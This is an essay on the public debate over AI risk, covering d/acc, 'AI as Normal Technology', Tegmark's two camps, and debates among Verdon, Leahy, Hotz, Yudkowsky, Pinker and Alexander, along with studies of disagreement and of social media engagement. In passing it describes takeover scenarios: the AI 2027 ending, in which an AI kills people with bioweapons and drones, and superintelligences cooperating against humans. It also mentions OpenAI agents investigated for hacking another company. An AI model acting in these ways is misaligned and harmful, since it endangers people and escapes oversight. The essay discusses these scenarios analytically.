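Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a position of his own in a November 2023 essay called "My techno-optimism". The essay includes three versions of a popular meme about a boy on a road. In the accelerationist version, the road leads to a bright castle and a bear is chasing the boy, so slowing down would kill him. In the version for people who distrust technology, the road leads to a dark castle, and the bright one is behind him or off to the side. In Buterin's own version, there is a bear and a fork in the road, so the boy has to keep moving and choose the right way.

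Buterin called his position d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential". He proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. A vaccine is a simple example, since it protects people without giving anyone much power over others.

In a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with roots in effective altruism, Rob Wiblin said that Buterin's essay might be the only thing that both Marc Andreessen and the AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes account had ever shared approvingly. Buterin explained that he had taken two groups' greatest fears seriously. One group most fears that AI will kill everyone, and the other most fears a world government that uses AI to become a dictatorship nobody can escape. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint that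 both sides had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

Buterin put his p(doom) at about 10 percent in 2023 and slightly lower in 2024. Wiblin's was similar, and he called it almost the most inconvenient figure to have. Hurrying would make sense if the risk were one in a thousand and would be crazy if it were one in two, but at 10 percent it is hard to say. d/acc appeals to people in that position because it gives them something useful to do without having to settle the question.

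Spreading AI among many groups makes the world safer only if none of them gets too far ahead, so the case for it depends on a forecast. Buterin explained how one group could pull ahead. If every AI doubles its capability each year, a 10 percent lead stays at 10 percent. But AIs might improve faster as they become more capable. If each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, and two of them start at 1 and 1.1, the faster one will have reached 110 by the time the slower one reaches 10, making it eleven times as capable.

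The d/acc idea found some institutional support. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, ran a program for founders working on defensive technology. It paid their living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. According to Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), an Ethereum conference held a one-day d/acc summit on subjects from biodefense to decentralized AI.

Buterin published a follow-up on January 5, 2025, according to Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto*. Coinlive, another cryptocurrency site, summarizes his two main proposals for AI safety as legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism built into industrial hardware. Both would restrict AI companies, and many accelerationists would call anyone who proposed a pause a decel. Andreessen probably found d/acc easier to applaud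 before it included a mechanism that could halt work at companies he invests in.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that both camps, in their utopian and dystopian visions of AI, tend to treat it as a separate species. They reject that view and compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies despite their enormous effects on the world. They use "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it, though a reader could accept the description and still reject the prediction.

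One critic thought Narayanan and Kapoor moved too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is like earlier technologies. The critic added that their policy conclusions might still be right, but because AI is not normal and the West must not fall behind in defending itself. This resembles the case of Omar and Tom in the earlier example, who both want to build AI fast but have almost nothing else in common.

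"AI as Normal Technology" became a catchphrase. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, thought it could become the next "surveillance capitalism" and expected people to misunderstand "normal" in ways that would start useful conversations. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) introduced Kapoor's argument as a challenge to the idea that AI is an existential threat. Authors Alliance advertised the argument in its *Future Knowledge live recording* (January 2026) as a way past "utopian hype and dystopian fears".

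Both descriptions are fair. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the accelerationists' picture of the future as well as the doomers', but they agree with most accelerationists that extinction isn't the thing to worry about. The OpenAI incident that Phillips cites, in which agents were investigated for hacking another company, is also awkward for their prediction. It doesn't show that the agents were superintelligent, but electricity has never caused a problem of this kind.

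### Tegmark's two camps

By 2025 Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, was tired of people asking him, "Are you a boomer or a doomer?" He thought the question hid an important split among people who say they care about AI safety. Those in "Camp A" want to race to superintelligence safely, because they think someone will build it anyway and would rather their own company or country did. Those in "Camp B" don't want anyone to race. Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, and Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

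Tegmark cited the signatures on two statements as evidence. Members of both camps, including Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In 2025 he invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign a new statement against the race to superintelligence, and none did. He admitted that a person's employer didn't determine their camp. Someone at one of these companies told Tegmark he would have signed but feared for his career. Tegmark invited people in that position to promise to sign if enough of their colleagues did too.

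A politician who needs to know what safety advocates want would learn more from this division than from "boomer or doomer". But Tegmark had asked safety advocates "Which side of the AI safety community are you in?", and several readers thought he was starting another fight. One argued that two incompatible strategies don't mean there are two groups. The reader thought the people involved were mostly confused about a hard subject and could still change their minds, which would be harder once they had joined a side. The reader also argued that advocates of caution should do well in a discussion and badly in a fight, because they have strong arguments but are a minority. Like Critch and Krueger, this reader gave climate change in the United States as a warning.

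The most forceful reply was that people should stop pretending that racing to superintelligence is "just a view". On this account, Camp A is doing something that endangers everyone else, and calling its position nuanced is like saying the same about statisticians who denied that smoking causes cancer. The person who made this argument wanted people to admit there was a conflict, but wasn't recommending that anyone shame Camp A or polarize the debate.

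That is a good reason to criticize the companies in the race openly, but a weaker reason to ask everyone else to pick a side, since many safety advocates don't run a company and haven't decided what they think. Another participant doubted that climate change was a useful warning, because in most countries it hasn't divided the parties as it has in America. The lesson still partly applies, since several of the leading AI companies are American.

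One effective altruist concluded that most of the movement's money and influence was in Camp A. Someone else responded with an informal poll of 39 users of the movement's forum. Five wanted AGI never to be built, ten wanted a pause now, and eight wanted a pause if some particular event occurred. Twelve preferred other kinds of regulation, two were neutral, and two wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The first person replied, reasonably, that the people who vote in such polls don't control the money. But it isn't clear which camp the largest group, the twelve who preferred other regulation, belongs to.

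Tegmark's division also fit the following year's events poorly. Amodei and Altman had not signed his statement, but by September 2026 both were calling for slower development while continuing to build more powerful models.

### The two camps in 2026

One way to judge these efforts is by how journalists explained the debate to newcomers once it was back in the headlines. *Doomers and boosters*, a guide by the news agency AFP that the South African broadcaster eNCA published on September 15, 2026, begins by saying that the debate "has hardened into warring camps -- and a cautious middle".

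AFP's guide counts Amodei, Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the doomers, which puts someone who is building advanced AI in the same camp as people who want to stop the race. It then reports that critics call Amodei a hypocrite for developing the technology. He would be less open to that charge if readers didn't already think of him as a doomer. The guide counts Andreessen, Garry Tan and LeCun among the accelerationists, though LeCun's doubts about existential risk don't depend on believing that technology should always go faster.

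The cautious middle in AFP's guide consists of large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which AFP describes as trying to stay out of political trouble. The guide omits Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor, who had each argued for a position outside the two camps, as well as Gebru and the other researchers who study present harms. A reader who relied on it wouldn't learn that anybody objects to the fight itself.

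In political spending, at least, the two-camp framing is accurate, because the two sides are raising money to defeat each other, whatever opinions they share. AFP reports that Andreessen and his allies were funding political committees to support politicians who favor AI growth, and that Anthropic was leading an effort to match their spending.

Specialists have also kept some of the vocabulary. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, which began as a talk for new AI journalists, opens with puzzles that a two-camp division can't explain, such as why Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Yet he still calls the groups "tribes" in the title. Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder in this field.

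The fighting continued on X. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of attacks that September on former AI company employees and others who warn about AI. The attackers accused them of running a paid influence campaign, either for left-wing or globalist causes or to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Johnston, who sympathizes with the people under attack, argues that industry insiders were helping to spread these claims. By then both sides were arguing about who had paid for whose opinions, and people can't answer that kind of accusation by stating their opinions more precisely.

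## Whether combative style crowded out substantive exchange

A collection of insults isn't enough to show that combative style crowded out substantive exchange, because that also depends on what people would have done otherwise. People who complain about the tone of the AI debate usually assume that a better debate would have taken place. If two people spend an hour insulting each other on X, the insults displace a substantive exchange only if the two would otherwise have compared their reasons for expecting or not expecting a catastrophe, rather than done something unrelated, such as watching television.

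Hostility could crowd out serious exchange in three ways:

- Someone refuses to debate an opponent, or withdraws, because of the bad feeling between them.
- People misread each other because of the tone, and argue against views that nobody holds.
- People spend time on insults, and on answering them, that they would have spent on arguments.

There are examples of each, though it is often hard to show that hostility was the reason. Debates that take place are also better documented than refusals, because a debate leaves a recording and pages of commentary, while a refusal may leave only a private email.

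### Debates that people turned down

In December 2023, soon after Forbes identified Guillaume Verdon as Beff Jezos, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to debate him. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Verdon publicly refused to debate Patel in any form and accused him of being a crypto grifter. Patel then offered to stream the conversation live without a moderator, in case Verdon was worried about unfair treatment, but Verdon declined that too. Mowshowitz added that Verdon had previously backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety.

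Verdon had once been keen to appear on Patel's podcast, so he presumably didn't object to the format or the audience. Hostility is an obvious explanation for his change of mind, but he had also just lost his anonymity and was starting to promote a company, so he might simply not have wanted a well-prepared critic to question him live. Mowshowitz, who was also an opponent, gave no reason for the withdrawal from the Hendrycks debate.

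Verdon's next decision doesn't fit very well with the explanation that he was avoiding unpleasant opponents. He agreed to debate Connor Leahy, whose aggressive manner had bothered even some safety advocates, and the debate took place.

Eliezer Yudkowsky hesitated to debate Verdon for a different reason. He said he could do it in theory, but they didn't seem to disagree about which actions would cause which outcomes. As he understood it, Verdon looked at the same future and called it good. A reader replied that a debate that established this might be quite valuable. The reader had a point, especially since Yudkowsky might have been wrong about what Verdon believed.

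### Whether tone made people misread each other

Some of Mowshowitz's readers thought that he and Yudkowsky had both misunderstood Verdon. One quoted the claim in the 2022 statement of e/acc principles that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, meaning very capable machines with no inner experience. Verdon expected conscious machines to outcompete them. On that reading, Verdon and Yudkowsky do disagree about what will happen.

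The reader who blamed the tone of the debate thought that personal attacks had irritated both sides and stalled the discussion. That could be right, but another reader offered a simpler explanation: Verdon deliberately hid his meaning under irony and technical-sounding nonsense. This reader said the passage about zombies could be read in several ways. That is also a complaint about style, but not about hostility, since a friendly writer can be just as ambiguous. Vagueness made e/acc harder for its critics to understand, and Bayeslord had noticed in 2023 that it also gave them less to attack.

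Mowshowitz's essay was angry in places. He accused one of e/acc's defenders of gaslighting and said the debate had become a cesspool, though he also condemned Forbes for revealing Verdon's name. His readers still had a serious discussion in the comments. Within a few replies they had found a crux, whether conscious machines would have an advantage over unconscious ones. One person wanted evidence from both sides and suggested running experiments. Another argued that people are conscious because consciousness was evolution's shortest route to our abilities, but doubted that happiness is much of an advantage. On this view, the winning machines might be conscious without having lives anyone would value.

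The readers then argued about the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If the thesis is true, a very intelligent AI might not care about people at all. One person said their own position depended on rejecting the thesis, because they expected AIs of nearly any design to care about other minds.

Someone else tried to refute this with a thought experiment. Even if every superintelligence were kind, an engineer could put one in a simulation and keep asking it to predict what an AI that only wanted paperclips would do next. A machine outside the simulation could carry out each prediction, and it would then behave exactly like the unkind superintelligence that was supposed to be impossible. The argument is clever, but it only shows that such a machine could exist. As another reader noted, a person can accept that and still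 think such minds are very unlikely to arise.

The same people probably wouldn't have had a much better discussion under a politer essay. But they were on a forum where readers expect arguments, and the same essay on X might have led only to more insults.

### The debate between Leahy and Verdon

In the December essay, Mowshowitz wrote that insisting everyone who rejects e/acc must be a doomer or a decel makes conversation "completely impossible". Early in 2024, Verdon and Leahy debated for more than two hours. Mowshowitz took 80 notes on the debate and thought the moderator, who rarely intervened, had been fair. Both debaters said afterwards that it had gone well.

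Leahy and Verdon spent most of the first two hours on Verdon's views, including whether he valued growth and the capture of energy for their own sake. Leahy explained his own position later. Mowshowitz thought the focus on Verdon was a sensible use of the time, since Leahy's position was already clear. They also discussed what limits a society should put on competition.

Mowshowitz was surprised by how much he, Leahy and Verdon agreed on. He thought their ideas about how the world works were remarkably similar, and Leahy noticed this too. But their remaining differences were important enough to change the main decisions about AI. Mowshowitz came away with several cruxes he wanted to explore, and he credited Verdon with excellent questions, many of which had no good answer.

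Verdon also argued badly at times. According to Mowshowitz, he would make a reasonable claim, switch to a much stronger one a minute later, and then switch back. People do this in polite seminars too, so it isn't a sign of hostility, but it makes misreading more likely. A critic who attacks the stronger claim will seem unfair to anyone who remembers only the reasonable one.

Mowshowitz described three versions of Verdon. The first was willing to weigh costs against benefits, and Mowshowitz would have been happy to work with him. The second was civil but got carried away with physics metaphors. The third, an abusive troll, posted on Twitter and didn't appear in the debate.

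Verdon soon returned to trolling. He accused Leahy of grandstanding, then quoted a post by the account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes and claimed that Leahy had called for violence. Leahy had made the ordinary point that a state enforces its limits on competition, ultimately by force. Mowshowitz thought Leahy had chosen his words unwisely, but that Verdon had shown no real concern when he objected at the time. So Verdon seems to have understood the remark when he heard it and misrepresented it later, whether or not he had come to believe his own version.

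If hostility ever displaced serious exchange between the camps, it probably did so here. Mowshowitz had a list of questions and had studied Verdon's views more closely than most critics would have. After the new attacks, he wrote that he was glad he had done this once but saw "no need to ever do it again". He was still willing to discuss the questions, and the attacks may not have been his only reason for stopping, since writing up 80 notes might have exhausted anyone.

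The same man treated the same opponent very differently in two places within a short time, so his beliefs can't explain the difference. In a long conversation, an opponent can answer an insult immediately and everyone listening has to sit through the argument that follows, whereas on Twitter, followers who enjoy an insult can share it without seeing the answer. This suggests that the hostility came largely from the platform, and that people who were abusive there could still talk sensibly elsewhere if someone persuaded them to have a conversation.

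### Two conversations from 2023

Verdon had already done this in 2023, when he and bayeslord spent more than two hours discussing AI safety with Erik Torenberg, Dan Romero and Nathan Labenz on Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*. The listed topics include transhumanism, whether society will botch AI the way it botched nuclear power, and whether people are now in the position of Neanderthals before modern humans arrived. Judging by the timestamps, they spent a total of 28 minutes on objections to e/acc and the case for AI safety, and nine minutes on the Neanderthal question.

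None of the 14 topics is about anyone's character, although the last one includes the word "doomerism". The list doesn't show how politely people discussed the topics, but spending 18 minutes on the case for AI safety suggests they did more than mock it.

A second debate that year went wrong without much hostility. The programmer George Hotz and Yudkowsky argued on YouTube for 90 minutes, with Patel as moderator. Mowshowitz thought the first half went quite well but the second half went badly, mainly because Hotz got into questions he hadn't had a chance to think through.

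Early on, Hotz and Yudkowsky agreed that a sufficiently advanced intelligence could kill everyone. Hotz asked about aliens who had reached Earth, and Yudkowsky gave them perhaps a 5 percent chance of being nice. Near the end, Hotz said they had found "the whole crux", which was whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate with one another.

Hotz thought that AIs would be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. He thought that AIs unable to escape the dilemma would be too busy fighting each other to unite against people. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligent AIs would have every reason to look for a way out and be smart enough to find one.

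The two of them didn't settle this, but Mowshowitz's readers made more progress. One pointed to research on programs that can read each other's source code before choosing a move. Such a program can cooperate when it proves that the other will too, and betray it otherwise. Another reader asked how an AI could be sure that the code it received was the code its rival was running. Without a practical answer, the proof would be useless. Hotz could have used that objection, but he missed it because the subject is difficult, and better manners on either side wouldn't have helped.

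Readers also disagreed about whether the format was fair. One complained that Yudkowsky had to defend a whole position while Hotz only had to find one flaw in it, and compared this to explaining general relativity to people who had never heard of it while an opponent kept interrupting. Another replied that the most extreme scenario depends on several things all being true, so one flaw is enough to defeat it, though AI could still do serious but limited harm. People who disagree about who has the burden of proof will talk past each other even when they are friendly.

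The debate changed at least one listener's mind. This person had expected AGI within one to three years, but moved closer to ten after hearing Hotz.

### Alexander and Pinker

A much longer exchange, between the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander, began as a quarrel in September 2026. Shortly before, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with what Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe as a dire warning. Pinker had doubted AI disaster scenarios since at least 2018, and Alexander had helped write "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario with an ending in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone.

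On September 20, Alexander told Pinker on X that he had done enough calling people "paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his views in public. Alexander offered to debate him anywhere, at any time.

Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, where he compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. He objected that formal debates with an audience vote turn a complicated subject into a choice between two sides and reward clever put-downs. He thought people should bet on checkable predictions rather than on who persuades an audience. In the only such debate he had taken part in, which his side won, his opponent Malcolm Gladwell began by calling his hair effeminate.

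The refused debate between Alexander and Pinker does not seem like a loss. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) conceded that in-person debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one for a different reason. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable and wanted to read it back to him on stage while Pinker squirmed. Instead, both men wrote letters, which let them quote each other exactly and check what they had said.

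Pinker and Alexander spent part of their exchange arguing about who had insulted whom. Pinker apologized for any accidental offense, praised Alexander's integrity and denied ever having called him names. He still thought most doomer scenarios were "preposterous", including the one in which an AI turns people into paperclips, but he said attacking an idea isn't the same as attacking a person.

That didn't fully answer Alexander's complaint, which was that Pinker had said, or helped to spread, claims that people fear AI only because they are male and that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. Those would be attacks on people, and repeating an insult to a large audience can do as much harm as inventing one. Anyone with access to Pinker's old posts could check whether he made or spread these claims, so this is one of the easier questions in the debate to settle, but not one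 of the more useful.

In his letter, Alexander answered the arguments first and turned to the question of honor later. Pinker had objected that people worried about AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing, from animals to people to godlike machines. He saw an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied that his case doesn't depend on anything so mysterious. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass people.

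Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 the two took part in a larger argument about whether bigger models would learn to do simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two others on a table. Alexander predicted that they would, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and GPT-4 did it easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that progress would be exponential, and noted that the models of the day couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect it to stop right before AI reaches the human level.

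Alexander then drew on Pinker's own field to argue against him. Pinker has written about the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Alexander cited studies that found something similar in rats and primates, and pointed out that the AI models best at translating languages also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

This answers the first half of Pinker's objection well, and people who have repeatedly underestimated AI should be less confident about where it will stop. It does little to answer the second half. A machine far more intelligent than any person could still have to wait for the results of an experiment, which might give people more time to notice that something was wrong.

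Nine days after the letter, Alexander published his essay answering the charge that warnings about AI are a corporate plot. He thought this dispute, unlike many about AI, was easy to resolve, but he still spent a whole essay on other people's motives when he could have used the time to take the argument with Pinker further. But he may have had to answer the accusation before people who believed it would listen to anything else.

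Pinker's next reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), came at the end of November and took 52 minutes to read. He named its first section after the words "Really? Really?", which Alexander had imagined saying to him on stage. He began with the ending of "AI 2027" in which an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He noted that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, but acknowledged that 2027 was only the most likely year in the forecast when it came out and that its authors' median dates were somewhat later.

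Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, reviewed the exchange as a satire, written in the voice of the novelist. It gives Pinker two and a half points and Alexander one, and complains that the public sees only "a frightened man and a calm man". It is hardly a neutral summary, but together with the letters it shows how much ground they covered:

| Subject | Alexander | Pinker |
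|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | It keeps rising with each generation of AI and will pass the human level | It is a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems and not others |
| Estimates of the chance of extinction | Worth making, and high enough to be alarming | "Moods with decimal points" |
| AI's need for chips and electricity that people produce | People will hand over control | It protects people from a takeover |
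| Suffering in AI systems | There is some evidence for it, and doctors once wrongly ignored pain in infants | Concern about it is "depraved" |
| Safeguards | Limits on computing power | Liability for harm, among others |

Robbins concludes that Pinker and Alexander agree on the main practical points. Both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and neither wants to ban it. The point about a ban may be oversimplified, because Robbins also reports that Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. He and Pinker may agree about today's AI but disagree completely about what to do if alignment research fails.

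Pinker had asked people to attack ideas, not each other. If Robbins quotes him fairly, Pinker's use of a word as strong as "depraved" did not fully follow that advice.

The exchange between Alexander and Pinker suggests that hostility doesn't always crowd out serious argument. It began with an angry post on X, and about two months later it had produced three long letters. Pinker might never have written his if Alexander had not criticized him. Two strangers would probably have blocked each other after such a start, but both men had large audiences and a reputation for being reasonable, and Pinker admired Alexander.

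According to Shermer (2026), Pinker continued the argument with a more sympathetic host in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. The podcast episode's title suggests that listeners would hear little from the other side.

### What remains when people are polite

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, published an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes an effort of this kind in which small groups of opposing experts spent months in structured discussion. They moved very little toward each other, which suggests that hostility is not the main thing keeping the two sides apart. The project traced their disagreement mostly to different forecasts and different ideas about cause and effect, and much less to morals.

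This makes it hard to argue that all the two sides need is one civil conversation, but it doesn't prove that tone is harmless. The experts could have become stuck in their views during years of public hostility before they met, and people who sign up for months of discussion with their opponents are probably more patient than most.

Koçak and colleagues wanted to find out why people disagree without bringing them together. They studied episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many with scientists and people who work in technology. A group of language models broke down what each guest said about AI's risks into conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest seemed to assume but didn't state.

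On existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, for a total of 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82 percent of the pairs as contradictory, then searched for the premises responsible. The researchers separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if people settled another one first.

They also compared how often each type of premise caused a root disagreement with how often people used that type at all:

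| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present-day facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions made up the rest. Causal claims and forecasts account for about two thirds of the root disagreements but only about two fifths of the premises.

One of the pairs is Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as perpetual motion. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people's own AI assistants to block hostile ones, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

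The guests contradicted each other even though each was talking to an interviewer, with no opponent present to insult them. When the researchers applied the same method to claims about AI and human relationships, only about a quarter of the opposing pairs were real contradictions, so the models weren't treating every such pair as a contradiction.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check covered only the extraction, and language models also compared the arguments and classified the disagreements. Speakers left about 42 percent of their value judgments unstated. If the models missed many of those, conflicts over values are more common than the table shows. Podcast guests may also differ from people who argue on X every day.

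Still, the result fits the debates between named people. Mowshowitz's readers wanted to know whether conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones, Hotz and Yudkowsky got stuck on whether AIs could cooperate, and Alexander and Pinker disagreed about how far intelligence can go. Being nicer might have helped them find these questions sooner, but it wouldn't have answered them.

It is also possible to clear up a real misunderstanding and hardly change the overall disagreement. Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate the chance of catastrophe by multiplying three probabilities:

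| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses people this century | 90% | 50% |
| If so, its goals conflict with ours | 50% | 10% |
| If so, people fail to stop it | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 27% | 0.5% |

Suppose Ben has never listened to Ana's reasons for the first number because her friends keep insulting him. They then have a friendly conversation, and she persuades him completely on that point. His estimate rises to 0.9 percent. If she also persuades him on the second number, it rises to 4.5 percent, which is nine times his original estimate but a sixth of hers.

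Tone probably explains some of the missed debates and a fair amount of wasted effort, but only a small part of why well-informed people still disagree about existential risk. Tone could matter more in the long run. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements about forecasts and causes could harden into conflicts over identity and values, which evidence is much less likely to resolve. Events eventually settle forecasts about AI, as they did the one about the trophies. But someone who has spent years being called a decel or a grifter may be unwilling to admit that the other side's forecast was right.

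## Whether combative style raised attention, and for whom

Someone who says that e/acc's mockery "worked" could mean that people noticed it, that it changed their minds, or that accelerationists got the policies they wanted. Attention doesn't always lead to persuasion, or persuasion to policy. Attention is the easiest to measure, because X shows a view count under every post. Polls can show whether opinions changed, though rarely why. Policy leaves a public record, but so many people try to influence it that it's hard to credit a meme.

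More attention can mean fewer supporters. Suppose a mocking post has a million readers, wins over 1 in 1,000 of them and puts off 2 in 1,000. It gains 1,000 supporters and loses 2,000, a net loss of 1,000. If a plain post has 100,000 readers, wins over 1 in 100 and puts off 1 in 1,000, it gains 1,000 supporters and loses 100, a net gain of 900.

### What spreads on social media

The best evidence on which posts spread comes from American party politics. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analyzed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by news organizations and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. The researchers counted emotional words and words referring to the poster's own political side or the opposing one, using lists of politicians' names and identity terms such as "leftist" and "right-wing" to identify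 the political references. They then estimated how many more shares were associated with each extra word of each type, controlling for factors such as follower count and whether the post included a picture.

Each extra word about the opposing side was associated with about 67 percent more shares. The increases multiply, so if a post with no such words got 100 shares, a similar post would get about 167 with one and 279 with two. Words about the author's own side made no reliable difference. Negative words were associated with an increase of only 14 percent, and words that were both moral and emotional with 10 percent.

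The study's identity terms are the closest match to "doomer" and "decel" because they name a group instead of a person. Counted alone, each identity term for the other side was associated with 91 percent more shares. Posts about opponents drew laughter as well as anger. Among liberal news outlets on Facebook, each word about conservatives was associated with nearly three times as many "haha" reactions. That seems relevant to e/acc, whose founders bonded over making fun of people.

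However, Rathje and his colleagues counted references to opponents, which aren't always insults. One of the most popular posts in their data, with almost 83,000 shares, simply announced that President Trump had been impeached. People may have shared it because it was important news. The study is also correlational, so it can't show that adding an insult to a post makes people share it.

People can only share posts they see, and on X an algorithm selects most of those. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied that algorithm in February 2023, when e/acc was still a niche joke. For each of 806 American Twitter users, they recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets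 on either list, so a difference between the lists comes from the algorithm. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

The tweets the algorithm chose were more hostile to political opponents than those in the chronological list, by 0.24 standard deviations. They were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet the algorithm chose would be angrier than one from the chronological list about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the algorithm took no account of anger or anything related to it.

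Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like these. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall but liked its political tweets less than the ones in the chronological list. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so some of that time went to political posts they would rather not have seen.

The researchers then ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted. The result was less hostile, almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side; attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People seem to mind political hostility mainly when it targets them, which would explain why a camp can enjoy its own memes for years without noticing how they come across to others.

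The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit covered only two weeks, under an algorithm that X has since changed. But Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, found something similar in data from the fall of 2024. They compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed in their feeds. People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but the posts the algorithm promoted tended slightly to go against those values, with a correlation of -0.15.

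Epstein and colleagues suspect that when people argue with posts they hate, X's algorithm shows them more of those posts. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the likes, reposts and replies they recorded, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly. If they are right, safety advocates who kept answering Beff Jezos's provocations helped him find readers, and accelerationists who argued with AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes did the same for that account.

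Posts can also attract attention without hostility. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* covers posts by partisan accounts around two events in July 2024, the attempt to assassinate Trump and President Biden's withdrawal from the election. Hostility to the other party was normally the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own party became much more important just after its leader was attacked or withdrew. Solidarity may also have helped e/acc during the OpenAI crisis, when Sam Altman's admirers had an ousted leader to rally around. Milli and colleagues report that when Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down people's feeds on X, people liked and shared posts as much as before.

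### How far e/acc spread

Effective accelerationism attracted a lot of attention. When it was announced in May 2022, several people asked, with an expletive, what e/acc was, according to The New Atlantis. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become "just a buzzword". Beff Jezos started with a handful of listeners in late-night audio rooms and had about 67,000 followers by December 2023.

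The movement could also draw crowds in person. Roose's *The Automation Race* describes hundreds of AI enthusiasts, mostly young men, packed into a three-story nightclub in San Francisco to hear a DJ set by the musician Grimes. The party was in November 2023, a few hours after OpenAI held an event for developers and eleven days before the company's board dismissed Altman. E/acc's view of the future therefore already had an audience before the crisis put it in newspapers around the world.

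Kevin Roose's article on e/acc appeared in the *New York Times* on December 10. *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI* (2023), a post published the same day on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, described it as "a bit unclear" who the movement's leading proponents were. Without an office or a spokesperson, e/acc had gone from a tweet that baffled people to a *New York Times* feature in about nineteen months.

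Mockery probably helped e/acc grow, given what Rathje and colleagues found about posts that mention opponents, and Guillaume Verdon thought so too. But other factors could also explain its growth. ChatGPT had made AI the most exciting subject in technology, Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan brought large audiences when they adopted the label, and most of the national coverage came after the OpenAI crisis, which e/acc didn't cause. Anyone with access to Verdon's old posts could check how much the mockery contributed by comparing the reach of his insults with that of his posts about physics.

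Follower counts are also a poor measure of support, since some of those 67,000 people must have followed Jezos to argue with him or to see what he would say next.

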